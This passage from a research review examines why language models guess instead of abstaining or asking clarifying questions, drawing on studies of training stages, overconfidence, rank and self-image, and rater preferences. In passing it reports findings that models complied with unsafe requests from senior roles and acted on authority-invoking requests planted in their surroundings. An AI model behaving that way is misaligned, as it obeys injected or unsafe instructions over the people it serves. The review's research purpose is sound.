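| Stage | 8 billion parameters | 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 57% |
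| DPO | 53% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 51% | 66% |

Preference optimization raised abstention by ten percentage points in both model sizes, the opposite of what a simple version of the incentive explanation predicts. Reinforcement learning then lowered it by one or two points. This drop is consistent with the argument that a pass-or-fail reward gives no credit for abstaining, but it is small compared with the earlier gains.

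Questions that lacked necessary background were an exception. Tülu abstained less on these, with a sharp drop during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the example responses include too few such questions for the model to learn to handle them, which fits the frequency version of the imitation explanation. They put requests with an unclear purpose, such as "clean up the old customer records", in a separate category, where the training recipe did not produce the same sharp drop.

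Training models to reason at length before answering reduced abstention much more. DeepSeek R1 Distill abstained on 46% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3, the model it started from. It often mentioned the uncertainty in its reasoning but still gave a definite final answer. R1 Distill was trained to copy text from the full DeepSeek R1, which was itself trained with reinforcement learning, so a comparison of training stages would attribute the effect of R1's reward to imitation.

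*Stick to What You Know* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3, the successor to OLMo-2, refused more often after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning, and also made more claims that the evidence supported. This is another exception to the idea that preference training discourages models from withholding answers. OLMo 3's refusals rose during post-training, while OLMo-2's questions fell. The models and tests differ, but the contrast suggests that a model can learn to say "I don't know" without learning to ask.

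### Confidence rises more consistently

A model is less likely to ask if it assigns high probability to its guess. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five base models and their tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. Wrong answers to which the model gave an average probability of at least 95% per token were 10 to 35 times more common in the tuned models. In Qwen3-8B, they rose from 50 to 1,768. The base models also made many mistakes, but nearly always with lower probabilities that could have served as a warning.

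Part of the increase came from the chat format. When the researchers removed it and gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as the base models, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times more common than before tuning. The exact multiples are unreliable because the paper gives different counts for the same base models in different places. According to the paper, supervised fine-tuning narrows the range of likely answers, and preference optimization then makes the top answer even more likely relative to the others.

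Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found the same direction of change in four open training recipes. Between supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization, the models' average confidence minus accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose by 9.3 percentage points, while accuracy barely changed. Adjusting each model's probabilities with a single scaling factor removed most of the difference between stages. Preference optimization had made the models generally more confident without destroying the information about which answers were doubtful. Such a model could still identify good moments to ask, but would need to ask at a lower level of doubt.

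*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares training methods on identical data and reports that supervised fine-tuning kept a small Qwen model's confidence in line with its accuracy, while DPO and reinforcement learning made the match worse. Its DPO data also show how a preference for answering can enter training by accident. For trivia and school mathematics, the preferred response was the reference answer and the rejected one was an empty string, representing a complete failure to answer. Training on such pairs discourages a model from staying silent but not from answering wrongly.

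People's own habits are another possible source of overconfidence. According to the literature review in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), Xiong and colleagues suggested in 2024 that models overstate their confidence because they imitate how people talk about uncertainty. Base models should then do it too. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, had three base models and their tuned versions state how likely their answers were to be right. These are two of the three pairs:

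| Model and test | Actually correct | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base, school science | 82.2% | 49.2% |
| Llama 3.1 tuned, school science | 82.2% | 90.4% |
| Mistral base, academic subjects | 59.6% | 84.9% |
| Mistral tuned, academic subjects | 59.7% | 91.5% |

Llama's base model was underconfident, so tuning brought its stated confidence closer to its actual accuracy even though it nearly doubled that confidence. Mistral's base model was already overconfident by 25 points, as expected under the imitation explanation, and tuning added about seven more. A base model's stated confidence may not mean much, since it hasn't been trained to report its own accuracy. Still, by raising stated confidence, post-training can increase existing overconfidence in one model and create it in another.

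*Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) reports that base models matched human behaviour better than their tuned versions in almost every direct comparison, and that the gap grew across generations of Qwen. So if a finished model guesses more than its base version, it is probably not because it imitates the average person more closely. It could still be imitating a narrower group, such as experts who answer at once, as the face-saving explanation suggests.

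### Finished models differ enormously

Two models from the same company can differ more than a base model and its tuned version. Kalai and colleagues published slightly different figures in September 2025 for the SimpleQA pair described earlier. In their figures, o4-mini abstained on 1% of the questions and was wrong on 75%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and was wrong on 26%.

Part of the reason a model guesses less may be that it knows more, so a better measure leaves out the questions it got right. Of the rest, o4-mini guessed on

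$$\frac{75}{75 + 1} \approx 99\%$$

and gpt-5-thinking-mini on

$$\frac{26}{26 + 52} \approx 33\%$$

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, uses this measure for its own factual test. In October and November 2026, it reported rates from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

Human text alone can hardly explain gaps this large. Companies train on much of the same public writing, and people did not become much more willing to admit ignorance between one OpenAI model and the next. Developers' decisions must account for much of the difference, but they could have taught a model to abstain either by penalizing wrong answers or by adding thousands of example responses that say "I don't know". The companies have not published their training data, so outsiders can't rule out differences in pretraining either.

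Open models show similar gaps. Moon told models that a correct answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one 0 and an abstention 0.75, so answering was the better choice only when they were more than 75% sure. OLMo 3 abstained on 70% of 500 factual questions and Tülu 3 on 4%. Adding a sentence to the prompt that told them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised these rates to 97% and 76%. This narrowed the gap from 66 points to 21, so part of the apparent difference in character comes from how the models respond to a test's wording.

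By contrast, raising the value of an abstention from 0.5 to 0.9 with that extra sentence in place changed the average abstention rate of 12 checkpoints by less than one point. Like the agents in HiL-Bench, the checkpoints were not choosing responses by expected score.

All these figures measure abstention, not asking. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026) counts requests for clarification in a game where a player must work out which object a description refers to. The finished models it tested differed in whether they asked and in whether their questions helped. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model asked in fewer than 0.1% of cases. GPT-5-mini tended to ask about harder items. Without the option to ask, it had been right on 91% of all items but only 71% of those it later asked about. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model also asked, but only 42% of its questions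 were relevant to the task.

### Why base models are hard to test

A base model continues text, so it needs a prompt that sets up a conversation and gives it a role. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) notes that base models tend to be unstable when they answer questions directly, and uses three worked examples to stabilize them. It tests the examples with and without their lists and bold type, because a base model may copy the layout along with the task. If none of the answers in the examples includes a question, the model could just as easily copy that too.

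Chatbot transcripts in recent pretraining text also make it harder to isolate human influence. One reply that Jung and colleagues print, apparently from OLMo-2's base model, opens with the label "Assistant", calls the post "an interesting observation", gives a numbered list of reasons, and ends by asking whether any of them resonate. The person's reply to the same post turned the question around by asking why anyone would move food to a plate before eating it. The base model had evidently learned how AI assistants write before anyone trained it to be one. Llama 7B is a better guide to human influence because its pretraining text mostly predates such transcripts.

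Researchers could separate the causes better by training a base model directly with reinforcement learning, without any example responses. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes RL-Zero, a family of models trained this way on mathematics, code, instructions and a general mix, and its developers also released the data. Moon tested the general version for abstention. A grading model counted 20% of its replies as abstentions, but only 1% declined in their first sentence, so most of the abstentions neither answered nor openly declined. These counts don't show how many replies asked for a missing detail.

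Researchers could test this by giving underspecified requests to the Olmo 3 base model, its fine-tuned version and RL-Zero, with a simulated user to answer any questions. All three would need the same opening examples, some with a clarifying question and some without. If RL-Zero asked much less than the base model, rewards alone would be enough to suppress questions. If only the fine-tuned version asked less, the example responses would be the more likely cause. If the base model rarely asked even after an example of a good question, the low rate of asking would have to come from its pretraining text, including any chatbot output in it.

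## Do models ask less where a person would fear looking incompetent?

People who worry about looking ignorant ask questions more readily around some people than others, even when the answer would be just as useful. If models have inherited this worry from human text, how readily they ask should vary in the same way.

A fixed reward gives a model no reason to behave like this. In the earlier arithmetic, asking pays when its cost $c$ is below $1-p$, where $p$ is the chance that a guess is right. If a change of audience leaves both numbers alone, a model that follows the reward should ask just as often as before. The difficulty is that most changes of audience also give the model some other reason to keep quiet:

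| What changes | What face-saving predicts | Another reason for the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Listener's rank | Fewer questions to the head of the company than to a colleague | A senior person's time costs more |
| Being judged | Fewer questions when someone will assess the asker's competence | The model thinks it is in an automated test where nobody replies |
| Privacy | Fewer questions in a shared channel than in a private message | A shared channel interrupts more people |
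| Speaker's self-image | Fewer questions from a supposed expert than from a trainee | An expert is more likely to guess right |

*Avoiding Social Judgment, Seeking Privacy* (2026) offers a human parallel to the privacy prediction. It found that mothers took parenting questions to language models partly because Facebook groups had made them feel judged.

If a model asks less in front of an audience where a person would fear looking incompetent, a reward that ignores the audience could not easily explain the difference. The difference wouldn't prove that the model has a face-saving persona, though, since a model that copied how often people ask in each setting would show it too.

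### Training a model to see itself as incapable

The most direct evidence on self-image comes from Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They started from the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy, in which a single belief about oneself shapes how a person reacts, what they notice and whether they try. They chose three opposed pairs of such beliefs: worthless and worthy, unlovable and lovable, incapable and capable. For each belief, GPT-4o wrote about 343 short first-person reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone with that belief might react. The events were the same for every belief.

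The researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each set of reactions. Words that name the belief appeared in at most 1.2% of them, so the copies had to pick it up from the reactions themselves. The copies then took TruthfulQA, a set of 817 multiple-choice questions, with "I don't know" added as an option. To rule out differences in knowledge, the researchers compared the "incapable" and "capable" copies only on questions that both got right without that option. The table gives the average probability that each copy assigned to "I don't know":

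| Model | "Incapable" copy | "Capable" copy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, first training run | 9.8% | 3.1% | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second run | 12.1% | 4.4% | 2.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, third run | 12.9% | 3.7% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 20.3% | 3.6% | 5.6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 14.7% | 3.6% | 4.0 |

The incapable copies were not just repeating a phrase from their training. "I don't know" appeared in four of the incapable reactions and five of the worthless ones, yet training on the worthless reactions had a smaller effect on this test. General negativity also explains only part of the result. Across all the questions, the gap between incapable and capable copies was 6.8 to 15.8 percentage points in Llama and Qwen, while the gaps for worth and lovability never exceeded 3.2. Gemma's result was less specific to competence, with gaps of 11.9 points for competence, 7.4 for worth and 6.2 for lovability.

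The worthless copies were less likely than the worthy copies to state their own needs. Across 30 situations where the speaker needed something, such as rest or fair treatment, the gap was 12.5 to 15.3 points in Llama and Qwen and 6.9 points in Gemma. Wu and colleagues had predicted both effects before running the tests. They measured 17 behaviours in all, and several of their other predictions failed or held for any negative belief.

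Most of the controls concern a questionnaire that clinicians wrote for the study. It describes 96 situations, each with six possible replies, one per belief. After training, all ten models tested chose the reply matching their trained belief on 31% to 41% of the relevant items, up from 17%. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect. None of the questionnaire's replies appeared word for word in the training data, and removing the items most similar to that data barely changed the result.

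During training, the models had been told to be an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. The researchers repeated the questionnaire without that instruction, and again with the instruction "You are a helpful assistant." Every model still showed the trained belief, but the shift towards it shrank to 44–88% of its original size. The researchers didn't repeat the "I don't know" test, so we don't know how much of the effect on that test remains when a model is in an assistant's role.

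A prompt can sometimes produce the effect without fine-tuning. When Wu and colleagues stated the belief in a single sentence of the prompt, the rates of "I don't know" in the incapable and capable versions differed by 2.6 to 8.5 points in three of four models. Prompts did not reproduce the effect in Qwen3 8B, which had shown the largest effect after fine-tuning.

### What self-image could mean for asking

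A model's self-image can therefore change whether it admits ignorance while its knowledge stays the same. It may do so by lowering the model's confidence, since *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence helps predict whether it will abstain, even after accounting for its answer probabilities. But lower stated confidence can't fully explain Wu and colleagues' result. On a nine-point scale, Qwen's stated confidence was 1.4 points lower in the worthless copy than in the worthy one, and 1.5 points lower in the incapable copy than in the capable one. Despite these similar gaps, "I don't know" answers rose by 0.8 percentage points for worthlessness and 15.8 for incapability.

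The two main effects have opposite implications for clarifying questions. A model that readily admits ignorance should ask more readily. But asking also means stating a need ("I need you to tell me which records you mean"), which the worthless copies did less. The incapable copies were also 9 to 14 points more likely than the capable ones to stop trying after being told an answer was wrong, so their "I don't know" may be closer to giving up than to seeking help. Wu and colleagues measured only the probability of fixed replies, none of which was a clarifying question.

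The ratios also compare the two trained copies with each other, not with the original model, so part of the gap could come from "capable" training making a model less willing to admit ignorance. This matters more for commercial assistants, which resemble the capable copy more than the incapable one.

The instilled beliefs also differed from face-saving, which depends on the situation. Wu and colleagues found that the beliefs were largely independent of it. In Llama 3.1 8B, they subtracted how likely each reply was after a neutral prompt ("Say something") to isolate the model's response to the particular situation. The shift fell from about 22 points to 6 and no longer favoured the trained belief specifically. The training had therefore produced a general tendency to sound incapable.

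The study gives mixed support to the idea that ordinary human text could give a model such a self-image. Presenting the same sentences as the thoughts of someone called Sam still produced 75% to 81% of the questionnaire effect, so a model can pick up a belief from text about other people. But mixing in reactions based on other beliefs weakened the effect, and pretraining text mixes the self-images of millions of writers. Post-training on one consistent character is much closer to what Wu and colleagues did. Their result shows that self-image could affect whether a model asks, but not that it does so in any deployed assistant.

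### Rank in conversations between agents

Two 2026 studies gave agents different ranks and observed how they treated each other. *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi, 2026) looked for four patterns known from human conversation in six models. Each agent had a detailed character and a role from one of 14 pairs, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef, and conversations ran for up to 15 turns.

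Four of the six models used pronouns the way people of different rank do. In GPT-4.1's conversations, words such as "I" and "me" made up 2.3% of what juniors wrote and 1.7% of what seniors wrote, while seniors used words such as "we" and "our" more often. All six models were easier to persuade when the persuader had the higher rank, by 1.6 to 6.4 percentage points, and they complied with unsafe requests from seniors 2.0 to 3.7 points more often. Junior people tend to adapt their style to seniors more than seniors adapt to them, but the models showed no significant difference of this kind.

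Vijjini told Science News, in *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates*, that models are "simply copying what's happening in the dynamics of the real conversation." The evidence is that rank mattered about equally before and after preference optimization. In Mistral 7B, for example, the persuasion gap was 3.4 points after supervised fine-tuning and 3.8 after DPO. But Vijjini and colleagues did not test base models, so the pattern could have come from the example responses in fine-tuning.

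*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026), a master's thesis at Columbia University, found that rank affected language models differently from people. The thesis adapts a 1972 experiment by the sociologist Joseph Berger and colleagues, in which pairs of enlisted airmen judged whether rectangles contained more black or more white. Each man was told that his partner was either an officer or of lower rank. The men deferred more when they believed their partner was an officer, although rank has nothing to do with judging rectangles.

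In Barkett's version, two models rated the same film review from 0 to 1, learned each other's status, saw both ratings and could then revise their own. A model counted as deferring if it moved its rating towards its partner's.

| Pair | Status assigned | First model deferred | Second model deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano with a copy of itself | Equal | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with a copy of itself | First senior, second junior | 24.1% | 59.2% |
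| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | Equal | 75.7% | 77.9% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | First senior, second junior | 37.1% | 77.6% |
| GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-3.5 Turbo | First junior, second senior | 77.1% | 74.1% |

Rank produced a gap of 35 percentage points between identical models when explicit instructions made one the senior expert, whose judgement took precedence, and the other a junior trainee. In a pilot that gave only credentials, such as a doctorate and years of experience, the gap was 6 points and could have been chance. Barkett concludes that models follow instructions about authority but miss the subtler signals that people respond to.

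The thesis also concludes that ability outweighs rank, because making GPT-3.5 Turbo the senior partner did not reverse the hierarchy. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5 Turbo may have ignored the rank it was given, since it deferred in 74% to 78% of trials whatever its rank. And if ability mattered most, the stronger GPT-4.1 nano should have deferred less than GPT-3.5 Turbo when their status was equal, but it deferred almost as often. Both models probably deferred more than those in identical pairs because different models disagree more often, and a model can only move towards its partner's rating when their ratings differ.

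The two studies may differ because they set different tasks. Vijjini and colleagues' agents played roles in long conversations, and human writing contains many scenes between bosses and subordinates. Barkett's models returned a single number, which leaves little room for social behaviour. The results also overlap, since a prompt that casts a model as a teacher talking to the principal is itself an instruction to act like a junior. Both studies found that assigned roles change behaviour, but neither shows that an assistant reacts to rank without being assigned a role.

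Agents doing practical work may be less influenced by rank. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026), 16 models encountered requests in their surroundings that invoked someone's authority, and they acted on them at similar rates whoever the named sender was.

Even if rank strongly affected how much a model defers, we couldn't infer from that how often it asks questions. A deferential assistant might ask its boss more often, to be sure of doing exactly what the boss wants.

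### Has anyone tested the effect of audience on questions?

No published study appears to have changed the audience or rank, kept the request the same and counted clarifying questions. Several come close.

In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 74 web tasks on behalf of four kinds of simulated user: experts, older adults, young adults and people working to a deadline. GPT-6 Astra asked at least one question in 53.5% of runs that required an action, such as booking a stay, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 6.4%. The agents never saw the users' profiles, but each user phrased the task in their own words and left out different details. The study doesn't break down the asking rates by type of user.

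Another run in the same study could come much closer to answering the question. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the same opening requests again, and the only change was that the model also received each user's profile, including age, education and seniority at work. It wrote longer answers for experts and shorter ones for older adults. The published results for this run cover answer length, task completion and satisfaction, but not how many questions the model asked. If the researchers kept the conversations, they could count the questions without a new experiment.

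In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured both how often models asked questions and the effect of the user's identity, but in separate experiments. In one, they removed the subject from 142 factual questions, so that a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models asked for the missing detail or declined to answer 33.7% of the time, far more often than the models in Su and Cardie's test, probably because the omission was more obvious. In the other, the user claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher, but the medical questions were complete, so the models had little to ask about.

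Other benchmarks vary how the simulated user replies. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (2026) includes a nitpicking expert and someone who keeps changing their mind, and *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) includes users who are cooperative, vague or contradictory. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) varies the user's expertise, but it measures whether models object to factual errors.

### A test that would isolate face-saving

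A simple test could give an agent the request "clean up the old customer records" and a tool for messaging a simulated user who always answers. The request and the database would stay the same, and only a sentence or two about the setting would change. To test the effect of rank, the request would come from either a colleague or the head of the company.

The most important control is for the loss caused by interrupting someone senior. In the running example, asking is worthwhile if it loses less than 0.4 of the job's value. That loss might be 0.1 for interrupting a colleague and 0.5 for interrupting the head of the company. Even a model that doesn't imitate face-saving should then ask the colleague but guess rather than ask the head of the company. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) analyses a similar problem, in which agents compete for one person's limited attention. In its optimal policy,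 an agent with no other work left decides whether to keep searching or ask based on how many searches have failed.

To separate rank from cost, the experiment would need four versions:

| | Free for the next hour and replying at once | Busy, with every message interrupting a meeting |
|---|---|---|
| Colleague | Version 1 | Version 2 |
| Head of the company | Version 3 | Version 4 |

When a boss and a colleague are both free, models that hold back questions only to save valuable time should ask both equally often, but models that imitate human face-saving should still ask the boss less.

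A model might not believe that the head of a company has an hour to spare, and might ask fewer questions for that reason, so the test also needs two kinds of missing information. In one, the user leaves out something only they know, such as what they mean by "old". In the other, the user uses an abbreviation as if any database administrator would know it. Asking about either interrupts the boss equally, but only asking about the abbreviation exposes the model's ignorance. If the model is saving face, a user's high rank should reduce questions about the abbreviation more than questions about "old".

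The requester's rank could also change how the model interprets the request, for instance if it treats senior people's wording as more precise. To test for this, researchers could ask the model in separate runs how likely each possible meaning of the request is, and check that its estimates don't change with the requester's rank.

The other three predictions need their own controls:

- **Being judged.** One version would say that a manager will review the agent's competence, and another that the manager will review the messaging software. Both mention a review, but only one threatens the agent's image. Researchers could also check whether the model suspects an artificial test, using the scale from 0 to 3 in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026).
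- **Privacy.** The agent would send its questions either privately or to a shared channel whose other members have turned off notifications, so that a public question interrupts nobody else.
- **Self-image.** The prompt would describe the agent as either a renowned database expert or a trainee. In both versions it would be the agent's first morning at the company, so the expert would know no more than the trainee about what "old" means there.

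Every version should identify the user. Sadi and colleagues found that stating any identity made answers about 45% longer than leaving the user anonymous. Comparing a boss with an anonymous user would therefore mix the effect of rank with the effect of stating an identity.

Researchers should count indirect questions and stated assumptions separately from direct questions. In politeness theory, as *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises it, speakers can choose anything from a blunt request to a hint. A model might ask a colleague "Which records?" but tell the boss "I wasn't entirely sure which records you had in mind." It would then be more polite to the boss but just as willing to ask. Testing complete versions of the request, which need no clarification, would show whether the setting also changes how often the model asks needless questions.

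The test only works on models that sometimes ask. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none, and a model that never asks can't ask less. The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. For an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from rate $p_1$ to rate $p_2$ at the usual 5% significance level, each version needs roughly

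$$n = \frac{7.84\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a drop from 50% to 40% would take about 385 runs per version, and detecting a drop from 50% to 45% would take about 1,560. Vijjini and colleagues found effects of rank that were mostly under five points, so a small pilot could easily miss a real effect. Researchers would also need to vary the tasks and wording, because repeating one prompt a thousand times shows only how the model responds to that prompt.

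If the effect persisted under these controls, researchers could test checkpoints from each training stage to help find out where the model learned it. An audience effect in the base model would suggest that the model learned it from pretraining text. If the effect appeared only during preference optimization, the reward might not have been fixed after all, because raters could have penalized questions more harshly in some settings than in others.

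## Do raters pass on a human dislike of questions?

The incentive and imitation explanations could describe different parts of the same process. People who think asking looks incompetent may give questions low ratings. When developers train on those ratings, the model learns to guess because guesses score higher. The reward would cause the guessing, as the incentive explanation holds, but the reward would reflect a human norm. Developers also often use a language model as the rater, and it can pass on the same norm because it learned from human text what a good reply looks like.

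### How often rated responses contain questions

Shaikh and colleagues searched for questions in the two datasets they used to train Mistral 7B:

| Dataset | Role in training | Share with a question from the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | Examples for the model to copy | 11.83% |
| UltraFeedback, preferred responses | Made more likely | 13.77% |
| UltraFeedback, rejected responses | Made less likely | 18.35% |

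Questions were already scarce in UltraChat, which the model simply copies, so raters can't be the only cause. In UltraFeedback, the difference between preferred and rejected responses is far too large to be chance, but the preference behind it is mild. Suppose no pair had a question on both sides. Then, in pairs where only one response contained a question, that response lost

$$\frac{18.35}{18.35 + 13.77} \approx 57\%$$

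of the time. If some pairs did have questions on both sides, the true figure is higher.

In theory, DPO can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. If a question loses to an answer 57% of the time, the fully trained model's odds of asking are

$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \left(\frac{0.43}{0.57}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. At a common value of 0.1, the odds fall to about 6% of what they were, so a model that asked about 10% of requests would end up asking about fewer than 1%. Real training can stop well short of that. Shaikh and colleagues' own run produced only a modest fall in follow-up questions and no measurable fall in clarifying ones.

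The counts also include every kind of question, so "Would you like an example?" counts as much as "Should I delete them or archive them?" Nobody has published how many questions in the rejected responses the user needed to answer. If a prompt was already complete, a rater was right to mark down a clarifying question. The rejected responses may also have been worse in other ways, for instance if weaker models wrote more of them and asked more questions.

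A language model rated the responses in UltraFeedback, so the figures aren't direct evidence that humans dislike questions. The rating model may have picked up a human norm from its training text. Or it may have learned in its own post-training that complete answers earn more reward, and passed that preference on to the next model without any norm about looking incompetent.

The rating model's instructions could by themselves lead it to mark down questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reprints an influential prompt for such judges from a benchmark called MT-Bench. The prompt's criteria include "helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity, and level of detail". A reply such as "Delete or archive?" has little depth or detail, so a judge that followed this prompt might give it a low score. UltraFeedback's instructions could have had the same effect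 if they were similar.

Human raters don't obviously treat questions better. The Llama models whose timing worsened during preference training had learned from human preferences in datasets such as OpenAssistant and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. But the question counts cover only the synthetic data, so we don't know how often the raters in those datasets rejected a question.

### Why a rater might mark a question down

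A rater who dislikes questions may think that asking looks incompetent. Or the rater may be unable to see what the question would lead to, as in the one-turn ratings described earlier. The second reason would make even a rater who thinks well of people who ask questions dislike a useful one.

Herlihy, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots*, add that the rater is usually not the person who made the request. They had a language model classify 600 requests from OpenAssistant, and it judged more than 23% to be missing something important. One user asked for places to park near 72nd St without naming a city. A rater who assumes New York could accept a list of Manhattan garages as a complete answer, and won't be affected if the user is in another city. This is a conjecture, since Herlihy and colleagues didn't test raters.

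Showing raters the rest of the conversation would help to separate these reasons. Raters who marked a question down only because they couldn't see its value should then stop doing so. Raters who think asking looks incompetent should still prefer a correct guess to a question that led to the same correct result. Some of that preference would be impatience with an extra turn, but impatience should lower ratings equally for all questions of the same length, while a belief that asking looks incompetent should lower them most for questions that expose ignorance.

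People can change their ratings when they learn how things turned out. In *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), participants consulted a shopping chatbot, decided whether to buy something, and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, such as 8K resolution on a television, and everyone rated the service again.

| How the chatbot learned | Rating before the result (out of 5) | Rating after the result | Buyers who regretted the purchase |
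|---|---|---|---|
| From immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| From ratings given after a simulated result | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The participants' norms can't have changed in the few minutes between the two ratings. In their immediate ratings, they had rewarded a chatbot that claimed products had features they lacked, and they had no way to tell that the claims were false. The experiment tested exaggerated claims, not clarifying questions, so it shows that hiding results from raters can distort their ratings, but not that this is why questions get lower ratings.

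Raters may have no settled opinion of questions to pass on. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), argues that people often construct a preference on the spot from whatever cues the rating task provides. Removing the most inconsistent raters from the data flipped the majority verdict on whether a response was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Harm is probably harder to judge than a clarifying question, but if the argument carries over, a dislike of questions that appears in one-turn ratings could come from the rating format rather than from a stable human norm.

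### Judging questions by where they lead

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues included the later turns of the conversation in the ratings. They used AmbigQA, a collection of ambiguous factual questions, and created one simulated user for each answer annotators had accepted. If a model asked a question, each simulated user replied according to the meaning they had in mind, and a second model then answered each of them. The score for the first model's question was the share of users who received the answer they expected.

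Their main comparison started from models that had learned to ask about everything. The researchers sampled six candidate questions for each request and trained each model to prefer the better ones, as ranked in one of two ways. One ranking came from an existing reward model, trained on more than 3.8 million one-turn preferences. The other came from the simulated users' results. The table gives F1 scores, which here measure how well the final answers matched those the users expected:

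| Model's behaviour and training | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
| Always asks, supervised fine-tuning only | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, then one-turn ranking | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, then ranking by results | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |

Ranking by results beat one-turn ranking by 4.4 to 5.6 points. One-turn ranking even left Llama 3 slightly worse than supervised fine-tuning alone did. A judge who can't see the next turn is evidently poor at telling useful questions from useless ones. But this comparison can't show that such a judge prefers answers to questions, because the one-turn reward model only ranked questions against other questions.

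Some of the gain also had little to do with ambiguity. On questions with a single accepted answer, which left little to clear up, Llama 2 scored 25.4 when it answered directly and 38.3 when it had trained on results and asked first. The simulated users knew the expected answer when they replied. The researchers discarded replies that contained it, but the rest could still have given hints.

In a further experiment that compared questions with direct answers, Zhang and colleagues trained models that could do either, ranked both by results, and gave ties to the direct answer so that models wouldn't ask needlessly. Judging by the average number of turns, Llama 2 went from asking about 12% of requests to 56%, Llama 3 from 40% to 57%, and Gemma from 43% to 61%. Llama 2 became only slightly more discerning about when to ask. Its choices agreed with the human labels of which questions were ambiguous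 53.7% of the time, compared with 52.1% for asking at random at the same rate. It did better at recognising when its direct answer would be right, with 61.9% accuracy against 55.4% for random choices.

So training on results can make models ask far more often, but that doesn't settle why raters might mark questions down. Unlike human raters, the simulated users both saw the result and cared only about whether it was correct, so they couldn't have thought less of a model for asking. Zhang and colleagues also didn't train a matching model on one-turn comparisons between questions and answers. To test their suspicion that human annotators favour presumptuous answers, real people would have to rate the same exchanges with and without the later turns.

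### How people react to assistants that ask

In studies with real people, most of the participants knew how the exchange would continue. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) had three annotators compare two ways of handling each of 100 ambiguous questions: listing the answers to every reading, or asking which reading the user meant and then giving one answer. A majority preferred the clarifying question in 59% of cases and the list in 33%, with no majority in the other 8%. People who favoured the question mainly called it easier, more concise and more interactive, while those who favoured the list found it more specific and clearer. However, the study compared the question with a complete list, which takes longer to read, rather than with the single confident guess that models usually give.

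*CLAIM* (2026) tests a system that asks clarifying questions. Judges saw only the user's request and the outputs of two systems. Experts, general users and GPT-5 all favoured the clarifying system over most of its rivals, though less clearly over the strongest ones. People can therefore like a clarifying response without seeing how the conversation continues. But some of the rivals may also have asked questions, so the judges may have been picking the better question rather than preferring a question to an answer.

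A larger experiment directly compared asking with not asking. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing earbuds or a flat. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Every participant received one good recommendation and two that each broke a stated requirement, such as a lock that would arrive after the user needed it installed.

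| Measure | Assistant answered at once | Assistant asked first |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| Feeling that the assistant understood what mattered (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Accepted a sound recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time spent reviewing a response | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the two groups, although the assistant that asked questions should have scored lower if people thought less of it for asking. Participants also reported little extra effort. But they gave these ratings after seeing the recommendations, which were based on their stated preferences in one group and chosen at random in the other. Those who were asked may have liked the better fit more than the questions. The questions were also about participants' own tastes, which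 people don't expect an assistant to know in advance. They might have reacted worse to a question that exposed a gap in the assistant's knowledge.

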